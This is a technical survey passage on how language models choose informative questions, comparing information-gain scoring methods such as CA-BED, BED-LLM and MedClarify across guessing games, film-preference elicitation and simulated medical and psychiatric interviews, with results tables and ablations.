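Uncertainty of Thoughts deletes a possibility as soon as one answer counts against it. A patient without a fever might still have flu, so a single answer can permanently remove the right diagnosis. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree but replaces the deletions with probabilities. The language model estimates how likely each answer is for each possibility, and a program makes these estimates less extreme before applying Bayes' rule. With the paper's settings, if the user says yes, a possibility for which the model predicted "no" with certainty loses 70% of its weight relative to one for which it predicted "yes", but it stays on the list.

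CA-BED scores a question $q$ by

$$R(q) = \sum_a p(a)\, \max_{q'} R(q' \mid a),$$

where $q'$ is a possible follow-up after answer $a$. At the end of each simulated branch, the score is the total fall in entropy since the start. Each answer therefore counts according to its probability, and the program assumes that the assistant will then ask the best follow-up it has.

Here is a case where this matters. A router has eight equally likely faults, and the assistant can ask two questions. "Is the front light red?" divides the faults four and four, which gains 1 bit. Suppose the best follow-up after either answer tests a single fault and gains 0.81 bits, for a total of 1.81. The other candidate is "Can you open the router's settings page?" Half of users can, whatever the fault, so the question gains nothing by itself. But the page shows an error code that identifies the fault, and asking a user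 who can open it for the code gains 3 bits. If the user can't open it, the assistant can still ask about the light. The two-question total is

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Greedy selection chooses the question about the light, while lookahead chooses the one about the settings page. Lookahead would be unnecessary if the candidates included a better question, such as "What error code does the settings page show, if you can open it?" That question gains 1.5 bits immediately, so greedy selection would choose it.

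CA-BED's lookahead can't solve the earlier case of the blinking laptop, in which the number of blinks and the laptop model identify the fault only together. The lookahead assumes that answers are independent of one another once the fault is known. Under that assumption, if neither answer alone gives any information about the fault, the two together don't either.

To score a question, Uncertainty of Thoughts averages over the follow-up questions, while CA-BED uses only the best one, on the grounds that the assistant would never choose a worse one. Hu and colleagues found that averaging worked better with GPT-4 on four of five sets of tasks and tied on the fifth, although CA-BED's approach is more logical in principle. Their program's estimates may have been too noisy for the highest one to be reliable.

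Arnould and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 both ask and answer the questions in Twenty Questions, with 111 targets, and in 100 murder mysteries, each with five suspects to interrogate.

| Method | Murder mysteries solved | Twenty Questions won |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.6% | 57.7% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 60.4% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened answers, stopping at 80% confidence | 33.0% | 90.1% |
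| CA-BED | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0% | 89.2% |

CA-BED's headline gain of 21.8% over direct prompting is in percentage points. The relative gain, which is the measure Hu and colleagues used, would be about 55%. Conversations with CA-BED were 1.8 turns longer on average.

In Twenty Questions, softening the answers was enough to raise Uncertainty of Thoughts from 60.4% to 90.1%, slightly above CA-BED. Most of the improvement in that game therefore came from not deleting the right target by mistake. The results provide little evidence about lookahead itself, because every method except direct prompting used two-step lookahead. Hu and colleagues varied the depth and found that one step already performed well and that further steps gradually improved performance.

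Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it to name the murderer. It succeeded in 94.9% of the directly prompted conversations and 43.0% of CA-BED's. The researchers suggest that direct prompting often checks specific guesses, and a confirmed guess makes the answer obvious to a later reader. Even so, direct prompting evidently drew out far more information than its 27.6% success rate implies, and much of its failure in the mysteries may have occurred after the questioning.

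Small models released in 2026 still benefited from question scoring. In Twenty Questions, CA-BED raised the win rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 28.8% to 82.0% and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61.3% to 82.9%. With scoring, all three questioners won almost equally often, although their win rates without it differed widely.

### How many model calls a question needs

Direct prompting needs one call to the language model per question. Scoring also needs predicted answers, and the number of these grows with the number of candidate questions, the number of possible targets and the depth of the tree. The table gives the work needed for one question, assuming that the program doesn't prune or reuse anything. For the two tree methods, it also assumes three candidate questions and two possible answers at each step.

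| Method | Questions scored | What the language model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | 8 | 80 answers, for 10 products |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues, animals | 5 | 100 answers, for 20 animals, plus checks against earlier answers |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues, programming | 5 | None, because the sampled programs supply the answers |
| Grand and colleagues, Battleship | Up to 10 | One translation into code per question, for any number of boards |
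| Uncertainty of Thoughts, three steps | 129 | 129 sortings of the remaining possibilities |
| CA-BED, two steps, Twenty Questions | 21 | 2,331 probabilities, for 111 targets |

The number of calls can be much lower than the number of predictions. In *Guess Who?*, one call labelled every character as fitting or not fitting a question. Arnould and colleagues stored their predictions so they could reuse them elsewhere in the tree and in later games with the same 111 targets. This was possible because the probability of an answer depended only on the wording of the question and the target. An assistant whose users all want different things would have fewer chances to reuse predictions.

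Hu and colleagues reduced the number of tokens (word fragments) that GPT-4 used from about 9,200 to 4,700 by following only the more promising branches. The success rate fell from 67.3% to 63.2% in troubleshooting and from 71.2% to 62.2% in Twenty Questions with everyday targets.

In Grand and colleagues' Battleship trials, scoring questions raised the total cost of all 54 games from $1.20 to $2.50 for Llama-4-Scout and from $35 to $81 for GPT-4o. The full method cost only $1.44 with Llama, because a program also chose the shots and decided whether to ask, which would otherwise have required more calls to the model. That is about 1% of the $144 that GPT-5 cost under direct prompting. Scoring GPT-5's questions raised its cost to $368 without improving its play.

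## Ablation experiments: which step of choosing a question fails

Question scoring changes several steps at once, so when a model wins more games, any of those steps could be responsible. An ablation experiment removes or replaces one step while keeping the others the same. The size of any drop in the success rate shows how much that step contributed.

Choudhury and colleagues ran ablation experiments on BED-LLM, their version of question scoring. The results help show where direct prompting fails. A model may not propose a good question, or it may propose one but not select it. It may also fail to update its beliefs, and so choose a question that separates possibilities that earlier answers have already ruled out.

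### How BED-LLM builds its list of targets

BED-LLM follows the usual steps of question scoring, except that the model lists the possible targets itself before each question, aiming for at least 15, instead of being given them.

Without special measures, the list has too little variety. When the researchers sampled 200 famous people one at a time, partway through a game, a few names such as Vincent van Gogh made up most of the sample. BED-LLM therefore tells the model to write many names in a single list and to vary any features that the answers haven't determined. The program then treats every name as equally likely, because the model's probabilities are far too concentrated on a few names.

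The list can also contradict the conversation. In one game, the user's answers had established that the target was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. To catch such errors, BED-LLM has the model predict the answer to each earlier question separately for each name. It removes a name if the user's actual answer gets a probability below 20%. Here it removed both women, so GPT-4o-mini could evidently tell that they weren't men but hadn't applied that information while writing the list. Names that pass the check stay for the next turn, and if too few pass, the model writes more.

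The model then uses the list to propose 15 questions that would divide it. It predicts the answer to every question for every name, which makes 225 predictions for a list of 15 names. A short list may be enough, since in one game the researchers examined, ranking five questions using ten names gave the same order as using 85.

### Uncertainty that remains once the target is known

BED-LLM calculates the full expected gain, which means subtracting the uncertainty that an answer would still have if the questioner knew the target. Many earlier methods assumed that the target always fixes the answer, which makes the subtracted part zero. An invented example shows what that assumption can cost. Suppose four animals remain, and the model predicts these chances of a "yes":

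| | "Is it dangerous to people?" | "Does it have antlers?" |
|---|---|---|
| Moose | 60% | 100% |
| Wolverine | 60% | 0% |
| Raccoon | 40% | 0% |
| Ibex | 40% | 0% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Average entropy once the animal is known | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| **Expected gain** | **0.03 bits** | **0.81 bits** |

A program that rounds each prediction to yes or no chooses the question about danger, because the rounded predictions split two-two. A program that keeps the probabilities but skips the subtraction makes the same choice, because the answer to that question has the higher entropy. Only the full calculation leads to the question about antlers. The subtraction reuses the predictions the model has already made.

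### Eight methods, six models and 300 targets

The test was Twenty Questions with three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities, and "things", which ranged from plants and clothing to professions and mythical creatures. The questioner was told only which set the target came from. A separate language model answered each question and was given the target and the current question, but not the rest of the conversation. After every turn, the researchers recorded the questioner's best guess without adding it to the conversation. They counted a game as a success if the final guess was right.

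On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the settings and never lowered it. The researchers used six models as questioners: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. With three sets of targets, there were 18 settings in which the same model asked and answered, and the average rise in those was 40.4 points. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates and the average over all 18 settings.

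| How the questioner chose | GPT-4o, animals | GPT-4o, celebrities | GPT-4o, things | Average of 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% | 30.3% |
| Written reasoning, then a question | 62% | 63% | 49% | 39.5% |
| BED-LLM's candidates, model picks by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% | 38.6% |
| BED-LLM's candidates, program picks the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% | 55.4% |
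| Same, using answer probabilities but no subtraction | 88% | 64% | 49% | 57.6% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% | 70.7% |
| BED-LLM with unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% | 26.8% |
| BED-LLM measuring uncertainty over targets directly | 70% | 55% | 26% | 42.2% |

Each GPT-4o figure comes from 100 games, so a difference of less than about ten points within a column could easily be due to chance, though the averages are less noisy.

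Direct prompting trailed partly because it needed more turns. In longer games of 50 turns with Qwen2.5 72B, BED-LLM stayed ahead throughout, but the gap narrowed as the other methods eventually solved the easier games.

### Failing to select

In one ablation, the only change from the full method was that the model, rather than the program, judged which candidate question was most informative. The model still had the same checked list of targets and generated candidates in the same way. On animals, this change cut GPT-4o's success from 93% to 70%. GPT-4o was therefore passing over better questions it had generated, often enough to lose about a quarter of the games it would otherwise have won. The reasoning traces in the city game weren't enough to show this.

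All six models showed the same fault on all three sets, losing between 16 and 55 points, with an average of 32. GPT-4o-mini lost 41 points on animals, whereas Kobalczyk and colleagues found only a small gap for that model in their own animal game. The model in BED-LLM chose among 15 questions rather than five, so it may have had more chances to choose badly. The two studies also measured success differently.

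The rows between judgement and the full method break this loss down by step. On average, having a program look for the most even split recovered about 17 points. Replacing definite answers with probabilities added another 2, and subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the target is known added 13. The subtraction added about 20 points for celebrities and 9 or 10 on the other two sets, perhaps because questions about people more often lack a clear answer.

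Picking a question by judgement beat written reasoning in only seven of the 18 settings. GPT-4o did better by judgement on animals (70% against 62%), though that difference could be chance, and it did worse on celebrities and on things. A checked list and 15 candidate questions apparently helped these models little unless something other than the model chose the question.

Written reasoning was more dependable. Before asking its question, the model wrote down what it had established and what information would help most. This matched or beat direct prompting in every setting, with an average gain of about nine points. It takes little extra computation, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap between direct prompting and the full method.

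### Failing to update beliefs

BED-LLM did worst when the program scored questions against the model's unfiltered beliefs. On animals, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 25%, compared with 45% when questions weren't scored at all. The calculation was the same as before, but the list it used included candidates that the user's answers had already ruled out. If half the names on the list are women after the user has said that the target is a man, the program calculates that "Is this person male?" would gain a full bit of information, even though the user has already answered it.

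Other models showed this pattern less uniformly. Using unfiltered beliefs always did worse than the full method, and did worse than direct prompting in 11 of the 18 settings. It usually hurt performance more than letting the model pick by judgement. The clear exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where picking by judgement hurt more on all three sets.

The unfiltered figure probably reflects more than one fault. Choudhury and colleagues describe the replacement as the model's raw beliefs, so it may have lacked both the check against earlier answers and the measures that keep the list varied. A bad list also harms the final guess that decides the game as well as the questions. The headline comparison has the same problem, because the directly prompted model had no checked beliefs to guess from either. Some of the rise from 45% to 93% may therefore reflect a better final guess from the answers, as it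 did when a program chose the shots in Battleship. The comparison between judgement and calculation avoids this problem, since both used the checked list.

The losses can't simply be added up, because the steps depend on one another. For GPT-4o on animals, using unfiltered beliefs lowered the score by 68 points and picking the question by judgement lowered it by 23, which together is far more than the 48 points separating direct prompting from the full method. Accurate beliefs help much more when a program uses them to choose the question, and without them a program that scores questions can do worse than direct prompting.

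Two further experiments suggest that the conversation itself worsens the model's performance. BED-LLM normally predicts each answer from the target and the question alone. Adding the conversation so far lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 settings, by 4 or 5 points on average. GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 86%.

In the other experiment, the program added each possible answer to the conversation separately and had the model suggest targets that would then fit. It measured the entropy of those suggestions instead of the entropy of the answers. If the model's probabilities were consistent, both methods would give the same expected gain. In practice, this method averaged 42.2%, which the researchers attributed to the model's overconfidence about targets. When a model names Vincent van Gogh most of the time, there seems to be little left to find out. Judging the chances of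 "yes" and "no" is also easier than spreading probability sensibly over every famous person.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating more directly, using a 40-animal version of the same game. They derived two sets of beliefs from each model. For one, the model judged whether an animal fitted the whole conversation. For the other, a program used Bayes' rule to combine the model's separate predictions for each answer. A model that updated consistently would produce the same beliefs either way. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models drifted away from their own predictions after a few questions. The true animal's final probability was more than 30 percentage points lower in games that relied on the model's judgement of the whole conversation than in games that used Bayes' rule. The models had much of the knowledge they needed about individual answers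 but combined it badly.

### Failing to propose

The evidence on how well models propose questions is indirect, because none of BED-LLM's ablations replaced the proposed questions with better or worse ones. In the full method, every question came from the model itself. GPT-4o's questions were good enough to identify 93% of the animals, so a shortage of good questions can't have been its main problem in that setting.

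However, the model saw a checked list of possible targets while writing its questions, and was prompted to divide them. A directly prompted model has to work out the remaining possibilities while thinking of a question, and it may well think of worse ones. No experiment compared proposed questions written with and without the list while keeping the scoring the same.

Proposing questions may matter more on harder problems. Gao and colleagues concluded that weaker models often recognise a good question but can't come up with one, which is nearly the opposite of what BED-LLM's results suggest. Most models can think of "Is it a mammal?", but the models in Gao's study had to work out the central idea of a research paper, and it takes some expertise to think of a useful question about machine learning.

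When the targets were things, even the full method identified only 64% of them with GPT-4o and 26% with Llama 3.1 8B. In the failed cases, the true target may never have made it onto the list, the useful questions may have been missing, or the model may have predicted the answers wrongly.

### Questions about taste in films

An animal is a definite target, and most questions about it have definite answers. To test something closer to an assistant's work, Choudhury and colleagues had models find out what films a user would like. They took 200 people's ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and had OpenAI's o3 turn each person's ratings into a paragraph describing their tastes, which served as the hidden target. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and recommended ten films after each answer. The model playing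 the user then rated each film from 1 to 5 by how well it suited the paragraph.

BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher average ratings than those from direct prompting with every model tested, but the advantage was smaller than in the guessing games. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families.

Without the subtraction, scoring did no better here than direct prompting. The researchers give the example of a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about taste in films. There are many more questions of this kind about people's preferences than about animals.

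Several features of the test could explain the smaller advantage. BED-LLM used only about five sampled descriptions and eight candidate questions, and the model proposed the questions without access to the descriptions. Five questions also can't cover all the tastes described in a paragraph. Widely liked films may earn fair ratings from most users, leaving less to gain from better questions. Before the rating, the researchers also had the recommendations checked against the user's earlier answers and replaced any that didn't fit. If they did this for every method, they corrected one of direct prompting's main weaknesses, its failure to use those answers.

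### The time that scoring takes

The researchers timed Qwen2.5 72B on all 100 animals:

| Method | Time for 100 games | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 26 minutes | 45% |
| Written reasoning | 35 minutes | 51% |
| Model picks by judgement | 45 minutes | 61% |
| Program picks the most even split | 2 hours 31 minutes | 87% |
| Full BED-LLM | 2 hours 29 minutes | 95% |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 3 hours 11 minutes | 46% |
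| Uncertainty measured over targets | 41 hours 14 minutes | 68% |

The full method took 5.6 times as long as direct prompting. Nearly all the extra time came from predicting answers, since the model that picked by judgement also wrote lists and candidate questions and still finished in 45 minutes. Once a program has the predictions, the best scoring rule takes no longer to apply than the cruder ones. Removing the check against earlier answers didn't save time either, because the games lasted longer.

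### Errors that scoring inherits

BED-LLM uses the same model to list targets, predict answers and check targets against the conversation. The program makes better use of the model's information, but it cannot detect the model's errors. Suppose the target is a platypus and the model gives only a 10% chance that a platypus lays eggs. When the user truthfully says that the animal lays eggs, the program removes the platypus. If the model suggests it again later, the program removes it again, because it checks every new suggestion against all the earlier answers.

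Even rare mistakes of this kind add up over a long conversation. If each answer independently had a 2% chance of eliminating the true target, the target would survive 20 questions only about two-thirds of the time. The 20% threshold gives some protection because the program acts on a mistake only when the model is quite confident in it.

In most of the games above, the same model also played the user, which can hide these errors. As the user, it would probably say that the platypus doesn't lay eggs, and the check would then keep the platypus on the list. BED-LLM kept its advantage when the researchers paired different models, so shared mistakes can't explain all of that advantage. But two language models probably share more misconceptions than a language model and a person do.

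Kriz and colleagues found that BED-LLM barely helped a small Gemma model, which they attribute to the model's poor estimates of the possible targets and their answers. But Choudhury and colleagues' own version raised Llama 3.1 8B from 8% to 63% on animals, so small size alone doesn't determine whether the method helps.

A belief can also mislead even when it ranks the targets correctly. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, for which they specified the probability of every measurement and could calculate the correct beliefs. After one measurement, two proteins remained plausible, with probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B ranked them correctly but gave 64.3% and 35.7%. A program using those figures would expect a test that separated the two proteins to provide 0.94 bits of information, when the correct figure was 0.21. It might then use a question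 to settle something that was already nearly certain.

Collecting the predictions one at a time can also make them inconsistent. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026. In another, it gave a 90% chance that the price would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. Such contradictions were common when Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities in separate conversations and much rarer when they asked within a single one. BED-LLM also makes its predictions separately, so it may have the same problem, though predictions about animal facts should be less prone to it than forecasts.

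### Reasoning models that score their own questions

The six models in BED-LLM's experiments are old by late-2026 standards, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning greatly reduces the failure to update. When Filbry and colleagues switched it on in three models released in 2026, their beliefs moved much closer to the ones given by Bayes' rule. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own predictions for up to ten questions. In the protein example above, it calculated the 96.7% exactly.

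Filbry and colleagues then reimplemented BED-LLM with the same three models and compared it with a single prompt. The prompt told the model to list up to ten animals that fitted every answer, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. The prompted models matched BED-LLM over the course of the game and sometimes beat it. They conclude that reasoning models may no longer need an outside program to maintain their beliefs and score their questions.

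The prompt spelled out nearly the whole scoring procedure, so the model was still doing structured query selection, but in its own reasoning. The experiment didn't test the same models with a plain instruction to ask the next question, which is how most assistants work, so the comparison doesn't show that direct prompting has caught up.

Results for other recent models suggest that the plain instruction can still be improved. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, GPT-5 asked its questions without a scoring program and identified 42% of the targets in a category also called "things". The older GPT-4o reached 64% on things with BED-LLM. But the two studies used different simulated users and rules, and the BED-LLM study collected a guess after every turn without counting it against the questioner, so part of the gap may come from how each study counted a win.

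## Simulated medical interviews: questions that separate diagnoses

Diagnosis resembles Twenty Questions in that the questioner narrows a list of possibilities. But patients' answers are less reliable, and some diagnoses are much more common, or much more dangerous to miss, than others. Researchers usually test how language models question simulated patients rather than real ones. They take a written case, show the model a small part of it, and have another model play the patient.

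### Turning exam cases into interviews

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) takes its cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and from a smaller set of 140 dermatology cases. Each case describes a patient and ends with a multiple-choice question. The tested model receives that question, the options, and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. On each turn, it either asks the simulated patient a question or picks an option.

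In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the model must choose the best treatment. She also feels hopeless, can't concentrate and has lost 8.8 pounds, but this part of her record is hidden from the model. These facts suggest depression, so a model that asks nothing might treat only her insomnia.

The simulated patient was itself a source of error. When GPT-3.5 simply answered from the record, the record supported only 56% of its statements. Splitting the record into single facts and having GPT-3.5 select the ones that answered the question raised this to 89%.

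The table shows how often two of the tested models chose the right option on the MedQA cases:

| What the model had | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question and options, with nothing about the patient | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| The opening information, with no chance to ask | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| The opening information and permission to ask | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| The same, with a confidence rule for when to ask | 60.9% | 50.2% |
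| The whole record | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Letting the models ask questions reduced their accuracy by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, although GPT-4 did better. The models usually asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated questions or asked about things the record didn't mention.

GPT-3.5 also used the answers badly. The researchers removed the repeated questions from its finished conversations and rewrote the rest as an ordinary paragraph. With that paragraph, its accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than in the conversation and 2.3 points higher than with the opening information alone. Its questions had therefore drawn out useful facts, but it had failed to use them when they came as a dialogue.

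The confidence rule separates the decision to ask from the writing of the question. Before each turn, the model lists the information it has and what is missing, then rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times, and a program averages the ratings. The model may answer only if the average is high enough, and otherwise it must ask.

Part of the benefit came from asking more questions, since accuracy rose as the researchers raised the required confidence. The written reasons also improved the questions. In one interview, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned a history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. The researchers tried many versions of the rule and reported the best, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Even with these gains, Llama 3 70B made up less than a tenth of the difference in accuracy between having only the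 opening information and having the whole record.

The top row of the table shows that Llama 3 70B answered 46% of the exam questions correctly with no information about the patient, whereas guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. The wording of the question and options reveals a lot about the answer, and the model may have seen some of the questions in training. Accuracy in these interviews is therefore a poor measure of how well a model asks questions, as MT-InfoSeek's results from incomplete records also showed. Researchers have nevertheless used MediQ to test whether training on guessing games carries over to medicine.

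### How MedClarify chooses a question

MediQ's rule decides when to ask but doesn't compare possible questions. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, added that comparison. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The model lists five specific diagnoses that fit what it knows, with a confidence from 0.1 to 1 for each.
2. It proposes several questions. Most of them aim to count against the leading diagnosis and support one of its rivals, and one looks for a condition that isn't on the list.
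3. For each question, the model writes the list it would give after a "yes" and the list it would give after a "no". A program scores the questions from these lists, and the system asks the one with the highest score.
4. When the patient answers, a program uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's new confidences with the old ones.

The interview ends after ten questions, or earlier if one diagnosis is far enough ahead.

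One of the paper's cases is a 50-year-old man with severe pain in his lower chest. Suppose the list has four diagnoses and the model predicts the following chances of a "yes". The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Diagnosis | Belief | "Does the pain stop you from resting?" | "Does leaning forward relieve it?" | "Is it worse when you breathe in?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 40% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
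| Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Pancreatitis | 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 20% | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| **Expected gain** | | **0 bits** | **0.51 bits** | **0.27 bits** |

A "yes" to the question about resting is equally likely under all four conditions, so it can't help tell them apart, although the answer would tell a doctor how badly the man is suffering. The system instead asks whether leaning forward helps, and the man says it does. The probability of a heart attack falls from 40% to 10%, while the probabilities of pericarditis and pancreatitis rise to 43% each.

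A good question now is whether breathing in makes a difference, because the answer separates the two leading diagnoses. The man says it doesn't. That leaves pancreatitis at 67%, pericarditis at 17%, a heart attack at 15% and a clot at 2%. Two questions have reversed the order of the list, although a 15% chance of a heart attack is still too high for a doctor to ignore.

In the paper's version of this case, the man had pancreatitis. Under direct prompting, Llama 3.3 70B asked mostly about the heart and lungs, asked twice about differences in his pulse, and concluded that the blood supply to his heart was blocked or reduced. With scoring, it asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and reached the right diagnosis.

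### What MedClarify's score leaves out

The calculation in the table weights each answer by how likely it is. MedClarify gives "yes" and "no" equal weight:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(\text{now}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{after yes}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{after no}).$$

This can change which question ranks highest. For the laptop with eight equally likely causes, the formula gives the charger question $3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2.81) \approx 1.6$ bits, but its true expected gain is 0.54 bits. The charger question would then rank above the USB test, which splits the causes evenly and gains 1 bit.

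Information gain carries half the weight in MedClarify's full score. Another 35% goes to how much the two lists of diagnoses differ, measured by their chapters in the international disease classification. A question that separates heart disease from digestive disease therefore scores higher than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia. The remaining 15% rewards questions that keep the list broad, which partly counteracts information gain.

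### MedClarify against direct prompting

Wong and colleagues used 469 cases, including some from MediQ and the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The model started with only the patient's age, sex and main symptom, and had to name the disease without options to choose from. In the comparison condition, Llama 3.3 70B also kept a list of diagnoses, but wrote a single question to rule them out instead of scoring several.

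| Cases | No questions | Direct prompting | MedClarify | Whole record, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM (170) | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ (129) | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA (170) | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

The paper's main reported improvement, about 27 percentage points, is over asking no questions. MedClarify outperformed direct prompting by 5.7 points and asked slightly fewer questions, 8.96 per case compared with 9.81.

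Better questions may not account for all of the 5.7 points, because MedClarify also combined its beliefs across turns by Bayes' rule and the directly prompted system did not. The directly prompted system's confidence matched its accuracy poorly, with an average calibration error of 0.37 compared with MedClarify's 0.16. In Choudhury's animal games, accurate beliefs improved both the questions and the final guess, and the same could be true here.

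The advantage was smaller with a stronger model. On the MediQ cases, GPT-5.1 rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of about three patients, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 33.3% to 41.1%.

Some of the questions would be useless at a first appointment, because a real doctor would have to order the tests and wait for the results. The simulated patient has the whole record, including laboratory and imaging results, and can report them when asked. In one interview, MedClarify asked whether the patient had been tested for cold agglutinins, antibodies that clump red blood cells in the cold, and then asked for the result. When the researchers hid only the imaging results of the NEJM cases, MedClarify beat direct prompting by 22.8 points. A large part of its success may come from requesting test results.

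### Training on the qualities of a good question

Two other methods try to improve questions without calculating information gain. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on six separate qualities of a good clinical question: it should be clear, focused, answerable by the patient, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, and worded so that it doesn't push the patient towards one diagnosis.

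ALFA starts with about 24,000 follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. For a sample of these, a large model writes two new versions, one better and one worse in a single quality. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" The same model then checks that each change had the intended effect. Finally, ALFA uses DPO to train a separate model on each quality and averages the models' weights.

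Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 302 new multiple-choice cases in MediQ's simulator rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, which is 56.6% fewer errors. Training the model to imitate the forum's real questions had already raised it to 85.1%. Training on a general judgement of better and worse, without separating the six qualities, gave 85.8%, so separating them added only about seven correct cases.

The test also left little room for improvement, because the model that made the final diagnosis was right 86.8% of the time when it had the full information. ALFA did better than this, and Li, Mun and colleagues suggest that its questions guided the reasoning. But the difference is only about four cases, so it could be chance.

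Removing the training against leading questions did the most harm, lowering a 3B model's diagnostic accuracy from 87.8% to 81.8%. Another version of the 3B model asked questions that a judge preferred to the original model's 98% of the time, and medical experts also liked them, yet only 84.4% of its diagnoses were right. The researchers note that the forum records often lacked the facts these questions asked for. That may fully explain the lower accuracy, but a question can also have most of the six qualities without separating the diagnoses. For example, "Does the pain stop you from resting?" is clear, focused and easy to answer, but the answer may be the same for every diagnosis being considered.

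### Challenging the leading diagnosis

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) use disagreements to find questions. They tested their method on electrical, plumbing and mechanical faults rather than on patients, but it addresses the problem of settling too early on a plausible cause, which is familiar in medicine. They note that MAI-DxO, an earlier medical system, also had one of its roles challenge the leading diagnosis.

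One part of the system interviews the user and proposes a cause. A second part keeps a list of possible causes and uses the same answers to propose its own. If the two disagree, a third part asks for an observation that would distinguish between the two causes. If they agree, it looks for a competing cause that no answer has yet tested. The system stops when no such cause remains, when it has no useful question left, or after 20 questions.

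Suppose a water pump sometimes fails to start. One part of the system attributes the failure to the pressure switch, and the other attributes it to the capacitor that helps start the motor. The system asks whether the motor is silent or hums when it fails. A hum means power is reaching the motor, which makes the switch a less likely cause. It doesn't prove the capacitor is at fault, because something could be jamming the motor.

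The evaluation used 100 solved cases from technical forums. An automatic judge compared each diagnosis with the reported solution and scored it from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the method averaged 79.2. The same model scored 72.8 when it reasoned and asked questions without the method's structure, and 67.3 when it asked nothing. A version of the method that always asked five questions scored 72.3. The full method averaged 5.2 questions, so its advantage over that version didn't come from asking more. With GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the full method also scored about six to eight points higher than the unstructured interview.

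Removing the challenges to the leading cause lowered the score to 74.0, while removing the rule that updated the causes' weights lowered it only to 78.5. Accurate beliefs were essential in BED-LLM because it calculates each question's score from them, whereas this method finds questions by comparing explanations. Marozzo and Liò did not compare their method with scoring by information gain, so the experiment doesn't show which finds better questions.

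The system often listed the right cause but chose another. It would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best cause it had considered. When the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess by the user to ten cases, the system adopted the guess in two.

### Psychiatric interviews, scored turn by turn

Final accuracy doesn't show where an interview went wrong. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored each turn of simulated psychiatric interviews. Psychiatry suits this test because doctors usually diagnose from conversation rather than laboratory results. The study used 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders.

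The simulator matches each question to an item in the hidden profile and reveals only that item, in everyday language. If nothing in the profile matches, the patient denies the symptom or expresses uncertainty. Each new fact can therefore be traced to the question that prompted it.

On every turn, the tested model also lists the disorders it is considering. A program compares this list with the disorders that still fit the evidence. The question score counts a question as useful if it helps to separate the disorders on the model's list, or asks about something that one of them requires. Asking again about something already settled earns nothing. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Terra as the patient and judge:

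| Model | Question score (0 to 1) | Average turns | Share of required evidence collected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 69% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 15.1 | 73% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.55 | 7.3 | 67% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.32 | 11.5 | 58% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 19.4 | 63% | 41.5% |

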